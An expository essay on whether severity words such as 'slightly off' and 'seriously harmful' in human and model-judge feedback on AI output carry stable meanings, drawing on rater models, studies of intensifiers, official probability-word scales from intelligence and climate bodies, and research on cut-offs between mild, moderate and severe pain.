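# Severity words in AI feedback: do "slightly off" and "seriously harmful" have stable meanings?

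## What it means for a severity word to be calibrated

A severity word is a word or phrase that states how bad a fault or harm is, such as "minor", "severe", "slightly off" or "a major error". People who review AI output often use such words, as do the AI systems that now share the reviewing. Developers then act on these words. Some convert them into numbers and use them to train a reward model, which learns from ratings or preferences to give any response a numeric score. That score steers the training of another model. Other developers rely on a model judge, a language model that evaluates output in place of a human rater. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) regard this practice as critical to evaluating AI at scale.

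All of this assumes that "serious" means roughly the same degree of badness whoever wrote it and whatever it describes. A severity word is calibrated when its use matches a stated reference for how bad things are. A word can fail to match in several ways, which are easy to confuse.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day, and the chatbot answers five grams. The usual limit is four. One reviewer, Ana, calls the answer "slightly off", while another, Ben, calls it "seriously harmful".

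Ana and Ben may expect different harm because Ana pictures a healthy adult who takes one extra gram on one day, while Ben pictures a heavy drinker who follows the advice for a week. Or they may picture the same person and the same liver damage, but Ben uses the word "serious" for less harm than Ana does. Or Ana may be grading how far off the number is, which is one gram, while Ben grades what happens to the person who trusts it.

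Each of these needs a different fix, and averaging the two verdicts provides none of them. If Ana doesn't know what paracetamol does to the liver, somebody should tell her. If the two have different cut-offs, they need to see examples of where "serious" begins. If they are grading different things, whoever wrote the instructions has to rewrite them.

Evaluators can find a fault and still misjudge its severity. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of machine translation evaluation, reports that both language models and people, including trained experts, often found a major error but graded it too low.

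Drug regulators distinguish "severe" from "serious", though the words look like synonyms. The FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), a guideline shared with European and Japanese regulators, defines "severe" by the intensity of an event and "serious" by its outcome, such as death, a hospital stay or lasting disability. A severe headache is usually not serious. The difference has legal force because drug companies must report unexpected serious reactions within 15 days (seven if they are fatal or life-threatening), and severity alone doesn't trigger this requirement.

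Most instructions for rating AI output have no such note. Guerdan and colleagues point out that when instructions leave out context or define a property like "toxicity" incompletely, a single rater may consider several ratings correct. So Ana might have written either phrase about the paracetamol answer, depending on how she read the form that day.

### Severity, likelihood and confidence

Severity is how bad a fault or harm is. It differs from how likely the harm is and from how sure the speaker is of the judgment. The AI Act definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page separate severity from likelihood by treating risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Liver failure, for example, is very severe but may be unlikely after a single day at five grams. A reviewer who has never studied pharmacology may be unsure how severe or how likely it is.

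Ordinary phrases blur severity, likelihood and confidence. "Possibly serious" can mean a grave harm that probably won't happen, or a harm that will happen but that the reviewer doesn't know how to grade. A reviewer who can give only one label can easily combine all three judgments in it, and a reader can't separate them afterward.

Researchers who study exam marking also use "severity" to mean how harshly a rater marks. "Strictness" is a less confusing name for this, and it is one reason Ana's and Ben's labels can differ.

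### A simple model of a rater

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) model this formally in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. Item *i* has a true severity V_i. Rater *j* can't observe it directly and instead perceives f_j(V_i), where f_j is that rater's own way of perceiving harm. The rater then turns this perception into a label. In their model, labeling is probabilistic, so the worse an item seems to a rater, the more likely the rater is to give it a score of at least *k*. A simpler version is enough to show the main point. Each rater has fixed cut-offs, and the label depends on which of them the perceived severity has passed.

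In an invented example, Ana and Ben perceive the severity of five chatbot errors identically, on a scale from 0 to 100, and both choose from six words: trivial, slight, moderate, serious, severe, catastrophic. Ana moves up to the next word at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and Ben at 3, 15, 35, 55 and 75.

| The chatbot's error | Severity both perceive | Ana's label | Ben's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspells a street name | 5 | trivial | slight |
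| Gives a shop's old opening hours | 20 | slight | moderate |
| Gives an oven temperature that burns the dinner | 40 | moderate | serious |
| Gives the wrong deadline for a tax return | 60 | serious | severe |
| Recommends mixing bleach and ammonia | 80 | severe | catastrophic |

They agree completely about which errors are worse than which, and they never once choose the same word.

Two common statistics give conflicting results for Ana and Ben. Rank correlation measures, from -1 to 1, how far two sets of scores put items in the same order. For Ana and Ben it is exactly 1, which on its own would suggest that they are interchangeable. Kappa measures how often two raters give the same label, after discounting the agreement that chance would produce. Its formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Ana and Ben never give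 the same item the same label, so their observed agreement is 0. Each uses five words once, and they have four of those words in common, so random pairing would produce a match 4 × (1/5 × 1/5) = 16% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about −0.19, which is worse than chance.

A high kappa can also hide poor agreement on part of a scale. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026), a human reviewer checked the labels an AI judge had given on a five-point severity scale. The reviewer agreed with 98% of the 1s and 97% of the 5s, which kept kappa high, but rejected 15 of the 19 labels of 4. The scale separated the extremes from everything else but did much worse in the middle, where much real criticism falls.

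Ben's labels would be the same if he shared Ana's cut-offs but saw every error as 15 points worse than she does. His perceived severities would then be 20, 35, 55, 75 and 95, which he would label slight, moderate, serious, severe and catastrophic. So we can't tell from the labels whether Ben sees more harm or has lower cut-offs. To find out, someone has to describe the harm in other terms, for instance by asking both reviewers what they expect to happen to the user, or by telling them the consequences and asking only for the severity word.

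Statistical models of raters inherit this limit. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer ten questions about each of several thousand social media comments, and fitted a standard model from educational testing:

log(p_k / p_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side compares the chance of answer *k* with the chance of the next milder answer. On the right, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is for any comment to score high on that question, α is the rater's strictness and τ_k is the extra threshold for answer *k*. Estimating strictness separately keeps it from distorting the comment's score. But α changes in the same way whether a rater sees every comment as somewhat milder or sets every threshold somewhat higher.

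Their results also show that a high rank correlation can hide differences between scales. A scale built from the models' answers and one built from people's answers ranked the comments very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the two scales differed at the severe end, where the models had much higher thresholds for questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. On those three questions, the models' thresholds were also out of order, so a stronger answer did not consistently require a worse comment. The models still agreed well with one another on most questions, including the one about violence, so agreement among raters does not show that their scale works properly.

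### Degree words

Much of the vocabulary of criticism combines a base word with a degree word, an adverb such as "slightly" or "extremely" that weakens or strengthens it. The best-known theory of how this works is the psychologist Norman Cliff's. Hersh and Caramazza recount that in ratings Mosier had collected earlier, an intensifier pushed an adjective away from the neutral point and toward the extreme. In *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components* (1955), Cliff proposed that this push works by multiplication, and found support in Mosier's data. He published the theory in *Adverbs as Multipliers* (1959). Tabach, who tested such words on a language model in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), summarizes the 1959 work as a survey showing that adverbs like "slightly" and "extremely" can act as stable multipliers of an adjective's intensity.

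Suppose, with invented numbers, that "off" sits 2 points from neutral and "harmful" sits 6, and that "slightly" multiplies that distance by 0.5 and "seriously" by 1.5. Then "slightly off" comes to 1, "seriously harmful" comes to 9, and "seriously off" and "slightly harmful" both come to 3. Changing "slightly" to "seriously" adds 2 points to "off" and 6 to "harmful", so even on this orderly theory, a reader has to know the base word to know how much difference the degree word makes.

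The later evidence for Cliff's multiplicative rule is mixed. If the rule held, calibrating critiques would be fairly easy, since one could measure a few dozen adverbs and adjectives and multiply. Wright, Gaskell and O'Muircheartaigh (1995), in *Testing the multiplicative hypothesis of intensifiers*, had the same people judge phrases with different intensifiers and found that the effects did not fit multiplication. They also noted that intensifiers often have little impact when different people see different versions, with one group reading "harmful" and another "very harmful". Nouwen, in *Vacuity and competition in models of intensification*, calls this finding "somewhat surprising". It is awkward for anyone who reads AI feedback, because the reader of a single critique, like each of those groups, sees one phrase and has nothing to compare it with.

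Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, offer a rival explanation of why some intensifiers are stronger than others. They suggest that intensifiers might add no literal meaning, and that listeners infer something extreme because the speaker bothered to use a long or rare word. They asked 30 people to guess the price of a laptop, a watch and a coffee maker from descriptions such as "phenomenally expensive", using 40 intensifiers in all. Longer and rarer words led to higher guesses, by about 9% per extra syllable. But length and rarity together explained only about 1.5% of the variation in the guesses (on a logarithmic scale). Differences between the people guessing and between the objects explained far more.

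On this account, the strength of "slightly" depends partly on what other words the writer could have chosen. So "slightly" might have a different strength on a form that offers reviewers only "slightly" and "much" than in free text.

### Comparison classes

The word "serious" implies much less harm when it describes a typo than when it describes an injury. Linguists explain this with a comparison class, the set of things against which a speaker measures something. *A CCG-based Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Comparatives* (2019) treats the threshold for a word like "tall" as a function of that set. In an example from *Is the Red Square Big?* (2019), Ganymede is a big moon, but it doesn't follow that it is a big celestial body. Degree words then shift the threshold set by the comparison class. A person needs far less height to be "somewhat tall" than "extremely tall", according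 to *Connecting degree and polarity* (2021), and both heights would be different for basketball players.

The effect is large enough to reverse the order of severity words. The FDA guideline mentions both a "mild" heart attack and a "severe" headache, and the heart attack is worse.

Some words depend on a comparison class more than others. Klecha, describing an account by the linguist Christopher Kennedy, contrasts "tall", whose standard comes from context, with "bent", which applies to any nail that isn't totally straight. "Off" seems to work like "bent", since any departure from the right answer counts, while "serious" works like "tall". If that's right, Ana's "slightly off" means little more than that the paracetamol answer contains a numerically small error. Ben's "seriously harmful" makes no sense until one knows which other harms he has in mind.

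### Four tests

A severity word can be reliable in one respect and useless in another, so it helps to test separate things.

The weakest requirement is order, meaning that a stronger word reliably marks a worse case. This is enough to pick the worst item from a list. Ana and Ben would both pick the advice about bleach, even though they use different severity words.

Spacing is a stricter requirement, because the distances between the words must be known and stay the same. Averaging depends on this. If the six words in the table are numbered from 1 to 6, a response with two "moderate" faults and a response with one "trivial" and one "severe" fault both average 3. But if each word stands for twice the badness of the one before it (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32), the first response averages 4 and the second 8.5. A reward model trained on the tie would then wrongly learn that the two responses are equally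 bad.

Researchers can measure the spacing between words by asking people to place them on a number line. Mutebi, Slack and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretation of verbal descriptors for response options*, did this for words on medical questionnaires. In one set, nearly everyone put "not at all" at 0, and the estimates for "a little bit" and "quite a bit" were 2.35 and 7.65. This set was one of the two closest to evenly spaced, so scoring its words with consecutive whole numbers would cause relatively little distortion.

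Calibration can also mean that raters share thresholds, so they move from one word to the next at the same point. An alarm level needs shared thresholds. Suppose a company sends every error that a reviewer labels "severe" or worse to its safety team. Ana would send one of the five errors in the table and Ben would send two, though they perceive all five identically. Mutebi and colleagues found hints of such differences in how people read questionnaire words. Readings of "somewhat" varied with age and education, and readings of "very severe" varied with income and with other illnesses.

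Model judges can correlate with human scores about equally well and still differ widely in how strictly they mark. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on the same essays. With a pass mark, a gap that large decides who fails. Correcting the models against a sample of human-marked essays cut the worst-case share of false fails from 56% to 10%.

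The last test is stability, which is whether a word keeps its meaning when the context or the language changes. A word could pass the other three tests within each task and still fail this one. Comparison classes are the most obvious threat to stability. Pooling labels from several tasks depends on it, because otherwise "serious" in spelling corrections and "serious" in medical answers would be recorded as the same number despite meaning different things.

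### Choosing a reference

Calibration is easier to check for probabilities than for severity words. If a forecaster calls many events "70% likely", anyone can later count how many happened. If about 70% did, the forecaster is calibrated, and even people with quite different values will accept the count.

Severity has no such count. Mishra and colleagues note that true severity is not directly observable, so a study needs a substitute. One option is a written guideline, as applied by trained raters. That gives consistent answers, but a rater who departs from it may only be disagreeing with the people who wrote it. Another is the collective judgment of a crowd, excluding the raters under test so that nobody serves as their own standard. This avoids relying on the guideline's writers but makes the majority the standard. When Mishra and colleagues switched from a guideline to a crowd, the demographic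 groups whose scores tracked severity least well changed. A claim that Ben is badly calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it names the reference.

Severity words can sometimes be calibrated against measured consequences. The FDA guideline ties "serious" to events that a hospital can record, partly by excluding hypothetical harm. "Life-threatening" covers a patient who was at risk of death at the time, but not an event that might have caused death if it had been more severe. Reviewers of AI output can rarely use measured consequences. They usually read the paracetamol answer before anyone has acted on it, so they have to imagine the harm they are grading.

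## Probability words: how people read "likely" and "possible"

The longest-running attempt to give vague words fixed values involves probability words such as "likely" and "possible", which describe a chance without giving a number. Intelligence agencies, climate scientists and drug regulators have published tables defining these words, and psychologists have spent decades testing whether people interpret them as defined.

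### Kent's table

In March 1951 an American intelligence report concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later a senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the report, what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked the rest of the board the same question, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

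Kent tells this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). He was most bothered that the board members had worked on the sentence together and approved it without noticing that they disagreed.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of words and odds. They first listed 11 phrases with odds for each, then saw that their evidence could never support such fine distinctions. So they started again from the odds and settled on five bands. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12, and the lowest band, "almost certainly not", meant about 7%. There are small gaps between the bands, so no phrase covers an event with a 15% chance.

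Kent did not assign "possible" a probability range, and he banned phrases like "serious possibility". He wanted to keep the word for events that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate. In this sense it covers everything between impossible and certain. But he knew that people also use it for a fairly low chance, somewhere below 40%, 30% or 20%, and later researchers repeatedly found the same two meanings.

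Some colleagues ignored the table and others laughed at it. Kent's most stubborn opponents, whom he called the "poets", thought that writing on such uncertain matters could convey only a general impression. Kent couldn't answer one of their arguments, that many readers are poets too and may miss the exact meaning of even a carefully chosen word. He wrote that he saw the truth in this and deplored it. He gave up on an official vocabulary and settled for pestering his colleagues. A survey from the same period, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

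In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a CIA history. An official standard took another three decades. According to the National Intelligence University, Congress responded to the 9/11 attacks and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons with a 2004 law that required evaluators to check whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly. A directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, followed in 2007.

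### Official scales

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the American intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015) now sets out seven levels of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Analysts must also keep likelihood separate from confidence. They may not write "high confidence" and "likely" in the same sentence, because "likely" describes the event and "high confidence" describes the analyst's grounds for the judgment.

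The scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate science, also has seven steps, but they overlap. "Likely" means any chance above 66%, so anything "very likely" (above 90%) or "virtually certain" (above 99%) is also "likely". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of the field, lists this scale alongside those of NATO and the European Food Safety Authority. The comparison below adds the two American scales.

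| Scale | "Unlikely" | "Likely" | "Very likely" or "highly likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent, 1964 | 20–40% | 63–87% | 87–99% |
| US intelligence (ICD 203) | 20–45% | 55–80% | 80–95% |
| Climate panel (IPCC) | 0–33% | 66–100% | 90–100% |
| NATO | 10–40% | 60–90% | over 90% |
| European Food Safety Authority | 10–33% | 66–90% | 90–95% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in an American intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in a climate report. Even a perfectly trained writer's probability words therefore match only one institution's definitions, and readers need to know which institution's.

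### What people take the words to mean

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, pooled 20 studies in which students, doctors, science writers and others had put numbers on 52 expressions. For most expressions, the average varied only modestly from study to study, despite differences in people, instructions and context. They took this as a sign that a common code might work. "Possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people. An average is a poor guide to such a word. If half of all readers mean 20% by "possible" and the other half mean 60%, the average of 40% matches neither group's meaning.

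*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople interpret probability words in medical settings. On average, people put "rare" at 10%, "possible" at 43%, "likely" at 72% and "very likely" at 84%. But individual answers ranged from 0 to 80% for "rare" and from 20% to 100% for "very likely". Although a couple of unusual answers can produce ranges that wide, the averages also varied between studies, from 34% to 71% for "common".

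Andreadis and colleagues conclude that patients may not even see a "common" outcome as more likely than a "rare" one. The ranges alone don't show this, because someone who puts "rare" at 80% may well put "common" at 95%. Ana and Ben, the two reviewers in the earlier example, likewise ranked every error identically but never chose the same word. To test whether people see "common" as more likely than "rare", researchers have to compare the same person's readings of both words.

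The review has stronger evidence about thresholds. On European drug labels, "rare" officially means a risk between 0.01% and 0.1%, and the average reader overestimates it more than a hundredfold. "Common" means 1–10%, but the average reader takes it as 59%. Patients who don't know these definitions will therefore expect side effects to be far more likely than they are.

Mosteller and Youtz also proposed that adding "very" to a word roughly halves its distance from the end of the scale. The health averages allow a rough check. "Likely" averages 72%, which is 28 points short of certainty, so "very likely" should average 86%, and its actual average is 84%. "Common" averages 59%, so "very common" should average about 79%, but its actual average is 60%. "Very" may seem to have no effect here because the averages for "common" and "very common" come from different sets of studies. Wright and colleagues,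 in the work on intensifiers discussed earlier, found the same weak effect when different people judged the plain and intensified phrases.

### Putting the numbers in front of people

An obvious remedy is to tell readers what the words officially mean. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested three ways of doing this, and a version without official numbers, on 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia. Everyone read the same eight sentences from US intelligence reports, which used "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" twice each. One said that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. After each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the reports' authors intended.

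One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the official table, and a third could hover over the word to see its range. The last group saw the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

Wintle and colleagues scored each answer by how much its range overlapped the official one. The official range for "very unlikely" was 5–20%. If someone read it as 1–15%, the two ranges shared 10 points (5 to 15) out of the 19 they covered together (1 to 20), for a score of 53%. They also counted how often the best estimate fell inside the official range.

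| How the official numbers appeared | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| Behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| On hovering the mouse | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets in the sentence | 66% | 82% |

The overlap scores look worse partly because narrow answers score lower. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 10–12% is well inside the official range but scores only 13%.

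Effort probably explains most of the difference between the groups. Only 47% of those with a link ever clicked it, on average for two of the eight sentences, and 46% of those with the hover feature said they had used it. Even among people who looked at least once, overlap rose only to 44% with the link and 49% with the hover feature. When the sentence itself gave the range, participants still put 18% of their best estimates outside it.

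People interpreted negative words less consistently than positive ones. Best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 21 points, against 13 for "likely" and "very likely", and estimates for "unlikely" matched its official range least of all. Wintle and colleagues suggest that "likely" makes people think of reasons why the event would happen, whereas "unlikely" makes them think of its absence without indicating what would happen instead. They also suggest that people get less practice with unlikely events, because people notice what happens more than what doesn't.

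People also tend to place negative probability words further from 50% than their positive counterparts. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989), found this for "unlikely" and "likely", and for most such pairs. The health averages fit this pattern, with "likely" 22 points above 50% and "unlikely" 32 points below it. ICD 203 and the IPCC place the two words symmetrically around 50%, which doesn't match how readers interpret them.

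### Across subjects and countries

Context also changes how people read these words. Wintle and colleagues compared their results with those of an earlier American study that used sentences from climate reports. In the intelligence sentences, people put "likely" at 73% on average and "unlikely" at 29%. In the climate sentences, the figures were 54% and 44%, only 10 points apart. The subject or the way the two scales print their numbers might explain the difference. The official definitions can't, because the IPCC's "likely" is stronger than the one in ICD 203. Training is of limited help, since weather forecasters learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases but still vary as much as other people when the context changes.

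In 2014, Budescu and colleagues extended the climate test to about 10,000 people in 24 countries. According to FERN's news item *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of interpretations agreed with the IPCC's meanings, rising to 40% when people also saw the numbers. People read the words as closer to the middle of the scale than the IPCC intended. Fordham University reports that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%, when the IPCC means more than 90%. Printing the numbers beside the words doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words.

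Translation adds its own errors. In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) asked 110 British and 84 Chinese psychology students to put a number on each of the IPCC's words, without showing them climate sentences or the official table. The IPCC's Chinese report had translated "unlikely" with a phrase that literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students put it at zero. Harris and colleagues used a better translation when they compared the two groups.

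The remaining differences were large. The median Chinese reading was 86.5% for "virtually certain", 70% for "very likely" and 50% for "likely", so "likely" was no stronger than "about as likely as not". The IPCC's Chinese word for "likely", *kěnéng*, can also mean "possible", and an earlier study had found Chinese speakers using it for probabilities from 20% to 95%. For the phrases other than "about as likely as not", the British students' answers were on average 32 points from the middle of the scale, compared with 20 for the Chinese students.

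Because each person rated all seven words, these data also allow a proper test of whether people put them in the IPCC's order. Only 37% of the British students and 6% of the Chinese students did. Harris and colleagues counted a tie as a failure, so many of the others may have given two neighboring words the same number without reversing any. When the researchers repeated the study with visitors to a park in London and another in Jinan, the figures were 20% and 9%. One London visitor, thinking aloud, said she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

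Chinese and British readers interpret the forecasts in the same climate report differently. Harris and colleagues can't say how much of this difference comes from translation and how much from culture.

IPCC authors disagreed about whether these findings justified a change. Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting on the 2014 study, quote one who thought the panel should consider it carefully. Another, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no reason to, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and none had seriously objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood the descriptions the same way, since nobody on Kent's board objected to "serious possibility" either, even though its members read the phrase differently.

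### Why "possible" sounds likelier when the news is bad

Readers tend to interpret the same probability word as a higher chance when the outcome is worse, which psychologists call the severity effect. This matters for feedback, which often pairs a probability word with a severity word, as in "possibly harmful".

In Bonnefon and Villejoubert's *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), 810 people in France imagined their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and also that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. For each condition, participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100%, in steps of 10, matched what the doctor thought. The best match averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness.

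Bonnefon and Villejoubert think the explanation is politeness. People often use words like "possibly" to soften something unwelcome, as in "you might be misinformed", which rarely expresses much doubt. The worse the news, the more a listener suspects softening, and so the higher the probability they infer. The researchers therefore also asked each participant whether the doctor had said "possibly" because he wasn't sure or because he wanted to be tactful.

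| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Share who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17% | 60% |
| Their reading of "possibly" | 71% | 74% |
| Reading among those who thought the doctor was unsure | 57% | 55% |

Severity barely changed the reading within either group, but it changed how many people suspected tact, which accounts for practically the whole effect. If only 17% had suspected tact about deafness, as they did about insomnia, the average for deafness would have been about 58%, slightly below the average for insomnia. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure both times showed no severity effect.

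Participants answered the question about tact after giving their numbers, so some may have picked "tactful" to explain a high number they had chosen for another reason.

Weber and Hilton (1990) suggested a "worry effect", in which a severe outcome draws attention to the higher probabilities that a word might cover. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), among others, argued that underestimating the chance of something bad is a worse mistake than overestimating it, which gives a cautious reader reason to assume a higher probability. Neither explanation requires the speaker to be tactful, which is an advantage because Harris and Corner (2011) found the severity effect in a study of environmental risks, where there is no patient whose feelings need sparing.

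However, the health review found a slight effect in the opposite direction for drug leaflets, where worry or caution alone should also have raised the estimates. People put a "rare" severe event at 10% and a "rare" mild one at 14%, and a "common" severe event at 43% and a "common" mild one at 50%. Readers may assume that severe side effects are less frequent, or they may not expect a leaflet to soften bad news. Each comparison rests on only three studies, so I would not rely on it heavily, but it counts against the idea that bad outcomes always raise people's estimates.

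An earlier experiment by Bonnefon and Villejoubert directly supports the politeness explanation for criticism. "Possibly" and "probably" implied higher chances when they qualified criticisms or impositions than when they qualified harmless statements. Bonnefon and Villejoubert also cite a count of American English in which 39% of probability terms were used to be polite rather than to express likelihood.

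Suppose Ana writes that the chatbot's paracetamol answer is "possibly harmful". She may be unsure whether five grams would hurt anyone, or she may be sure and putting it gently. A developer who takes her literally will give the harm less weight, while one who thinks she is being tactful will read it as "harmful". Because readers suspect tact more often when the news is worse, "possibly" weakens a serious criticism less than a trivial one. A program that gave every "possibly" the same weakening effect would therefore understate the worst faults relative to how people read them.

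A reader can just as easily make the opposite mistake and take Ana's real doubt for a tactfully worded verdict. Teigen describes both readings in medicine. Doctors may call a tumor "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and patients often see through the understatement, but some take it literally. Asking Ana to record severity and likelihood in separate boxes would remove most of the ambiguity, much as ICD 203 makes analysts separate likelihood from confidence.

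### Words or numbers?

People tend to prefer words when they give estimates and numbers when they receive them. In health care, most recipients in 10 of 12 samples wanted numbers, alone or with words. Speakers still have some decent reasons to prefer words.

One reason to prefer words to numbers is that a number can look more exact than the evidence behind it. A doctor who says "70%" seems to have calculated something, whereas one who says "likely" is plainly making a judgment. Another reason is convenience. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief complains that the seven-point scale is cumbersome and seldom used by analysts, and that debating "likely" versus "very likely" doesn't help a customer who only needs to know that something is likely. That's fair unless the customer would act differently at 60% than at 90%.

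One argument for using words is that they draw attention either to the chance that something will happen or to the chance that it won't, which numbers mostly don't do. Teigen and Brun described a patient who was considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly everyone who was told there was "some possibility" of its helping would advise her to try it, compared with only a third of those told it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. Both phrases stood for a chance of about 30–35%. Of the people who saw only numbers, 58% recommended the treatment.

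So the choice of words affected how people acted on the probability. Teigen counts this as information, and often it is, because speakers have a reason for choosing positive or negative wording. They call a chance that has risen from 30% to 60% "probable", and one that has fallen from 90% to 60% "not certain". But a speaker can also influence a decision this way without making any claim that others could check. Reviewers have the same choice when they call an answer "mostly right" or "not quite right".

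Giving people the number doesn't remove this influence. In another study that Teigen describes, people learned that a medical procedure caused complications in 2 of every 1,000 patients. They judged the complications to be worse when the researchers called this rate a "high risk" than when they called it a "low risk". "High risk" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that harm is likely, that it would be severe, or both.

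The best-supported compromise is to print the word and the number together. In a proposal for an IPCC (2016) meeting, Budescu suggested giving each word a default range that authors could narrow, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". This would keep the word's direction and let the width of the range show imprecision. It also leaves less for translators to get wrong. Staff in a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its words from 2004 to 2011 resisted at first, partly because percentages might look like scientific measurements, but later came to accept them.

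### From chance to harm

Some of these findings apply to criticism of AI output as they stand. Reviewers write "possibly" and "likely" in their critiques, and human readers will bring the same scattered meanings to them, including the suspicion of tact. (Language models' readings of these words need their own measurements.)

Raters probably neglect official definitions too. Readers in Wintle's experiment left the link to the definitions unclicked, and nothing about that depended on the words being about probability. A rater who has to open another page to learn what "major" means will often not open it. However, Wintle and colleagues studied people reading reports, and paid raters may be more diligent.

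The numbers for probability words don't transfer to severity words, so the 84% average for "very likely" can't be used to place "very harmful" on a scale. The halving rule for "very" doesn't transfer either, because it depends on the distance to certainty, and harm has no agreed maximum. The merging of "likely" and "unlikely" in climate sentences makes it more plausible that "serious" means something different for spelling than for medicine, but only studies of severity words can establish that.

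The remedy is also harder to apply to severity words. "Likely (55–80%)" helps because a percentage means the same thing to everyone, but severity has no such unit. A form could put a consequence in the brackets instead, such as "serious (needs hospital treatment)". This works only where the harms are of one kind, and a form that also covers wrong tax deadlines would need a different consequence for them.

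## Pain words: where "moderate" ends and "severe" begins

Severity words have come closest to having standard numerical meanings in the treatment of pain. Hospital staff routinely ask patients to rate their pain in words or numbers, and researchers have spent about thirty years working out which numbers match which words.

On a verbal rating scale, the patient picks from a short list of words ordered by strength, such as "no pain", "mild", "moderate", "severe" and "very severe". On a numeric rating scale, the patient gives a whole number from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain imaginable). On a visual analogue scale, the patient marks a point on a line, usually 100 mm long.

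Doctors have to convert numbers into words because many treatment rules use words. The best known is the World Health Organization's 1986 three-step ladder for cancer pain. *Comparative analysis of pain management protocols in pediatric and adult emergency medicine* describes the steps as non-opioids such as paracetamol for mild pain, weak opioids such as codeine for mild to moderate pain, and strong opioids such as morphine for moderate to severe pain.

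### How researchers find the cut-offs

Pain doesn't necessarily become "moderate" a third of the way up the scale. In 1995 Serlin and colleagues proposed setting the cut-offs by how much the pain interferes with daily life, rather than dividing the scale into equal thirds, and most later studies copied their method. *Cut-Off Points for Mild, Moderate, and Severe Pain* (Boonstra, Stewart and colleagues, 2016) applied it to the largest sample up to that time, 2,854 adults at five Dutch rehabilitation centers who had had pain in their muscles, bones or joints for more than three months.

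Each patient rated their average pain over the past week on the numeric scale, from 0 to 10. They used the same range to rate how much the pain disabled them in seven areas of life, such as work and self-care. Adding the seven disability ratings gave a total between 0 and 70.

The researchers then tried 28 ways of dividing the pain scores into three groups. One of these called 1–3 mild, 4–6 moderate and 7–10 severe. For each division they calculated an F-value:

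F = [Σ n_g (m_g − m)² / 2] / [Σ (x − m_g)² / (N − 3)]

The top part measures how far each group's average disability (m_g, for a group of n_g patients) is from the average for all patients (m). The bottom part measures how far each of the N patients' own disability (x) is from their group's average. F is high when the three groups differ a lot from one another and the patients within each group are alike, so the best division is the one with the highest F.

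The division with the highest F value (370) put mild pain at 1–5, moderate at 6–7 and severe at 8–10. The runner-up, which counted 7 as severe, had an F of 338. When the researchers resampled their patients at random 1,000 times, the first division scored highest 90% of the time, so its lead is probably not due to which patients happened to be in the sample.

The cutoffs may still depend on how researchers measured pain and daily functioning. In an earlier study of 456 similar patients, Boonstra's team had patients rate their pain on a line instead of with numbers, used a different questionnaire about daily functioning, and found that "mild" ended at 3 and "moderate" at 6. Many other teams could not have found that "mild" ends at 5 because they never tested that cutoff. Serlin's team, for example, tested only 3 and 4.

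The meaning of the words also depends on the sample. Boonstra's "mild" patients averaged 30 out of 70 for disability, or more than 4 out of 10 per area of life, which few people would call mild. F is higher when a division separates the patients into three more distinct groups, whatever the level of disability in each, so the least disabled group is still called "mild" even if everyone in the sample needs rehabilitation.

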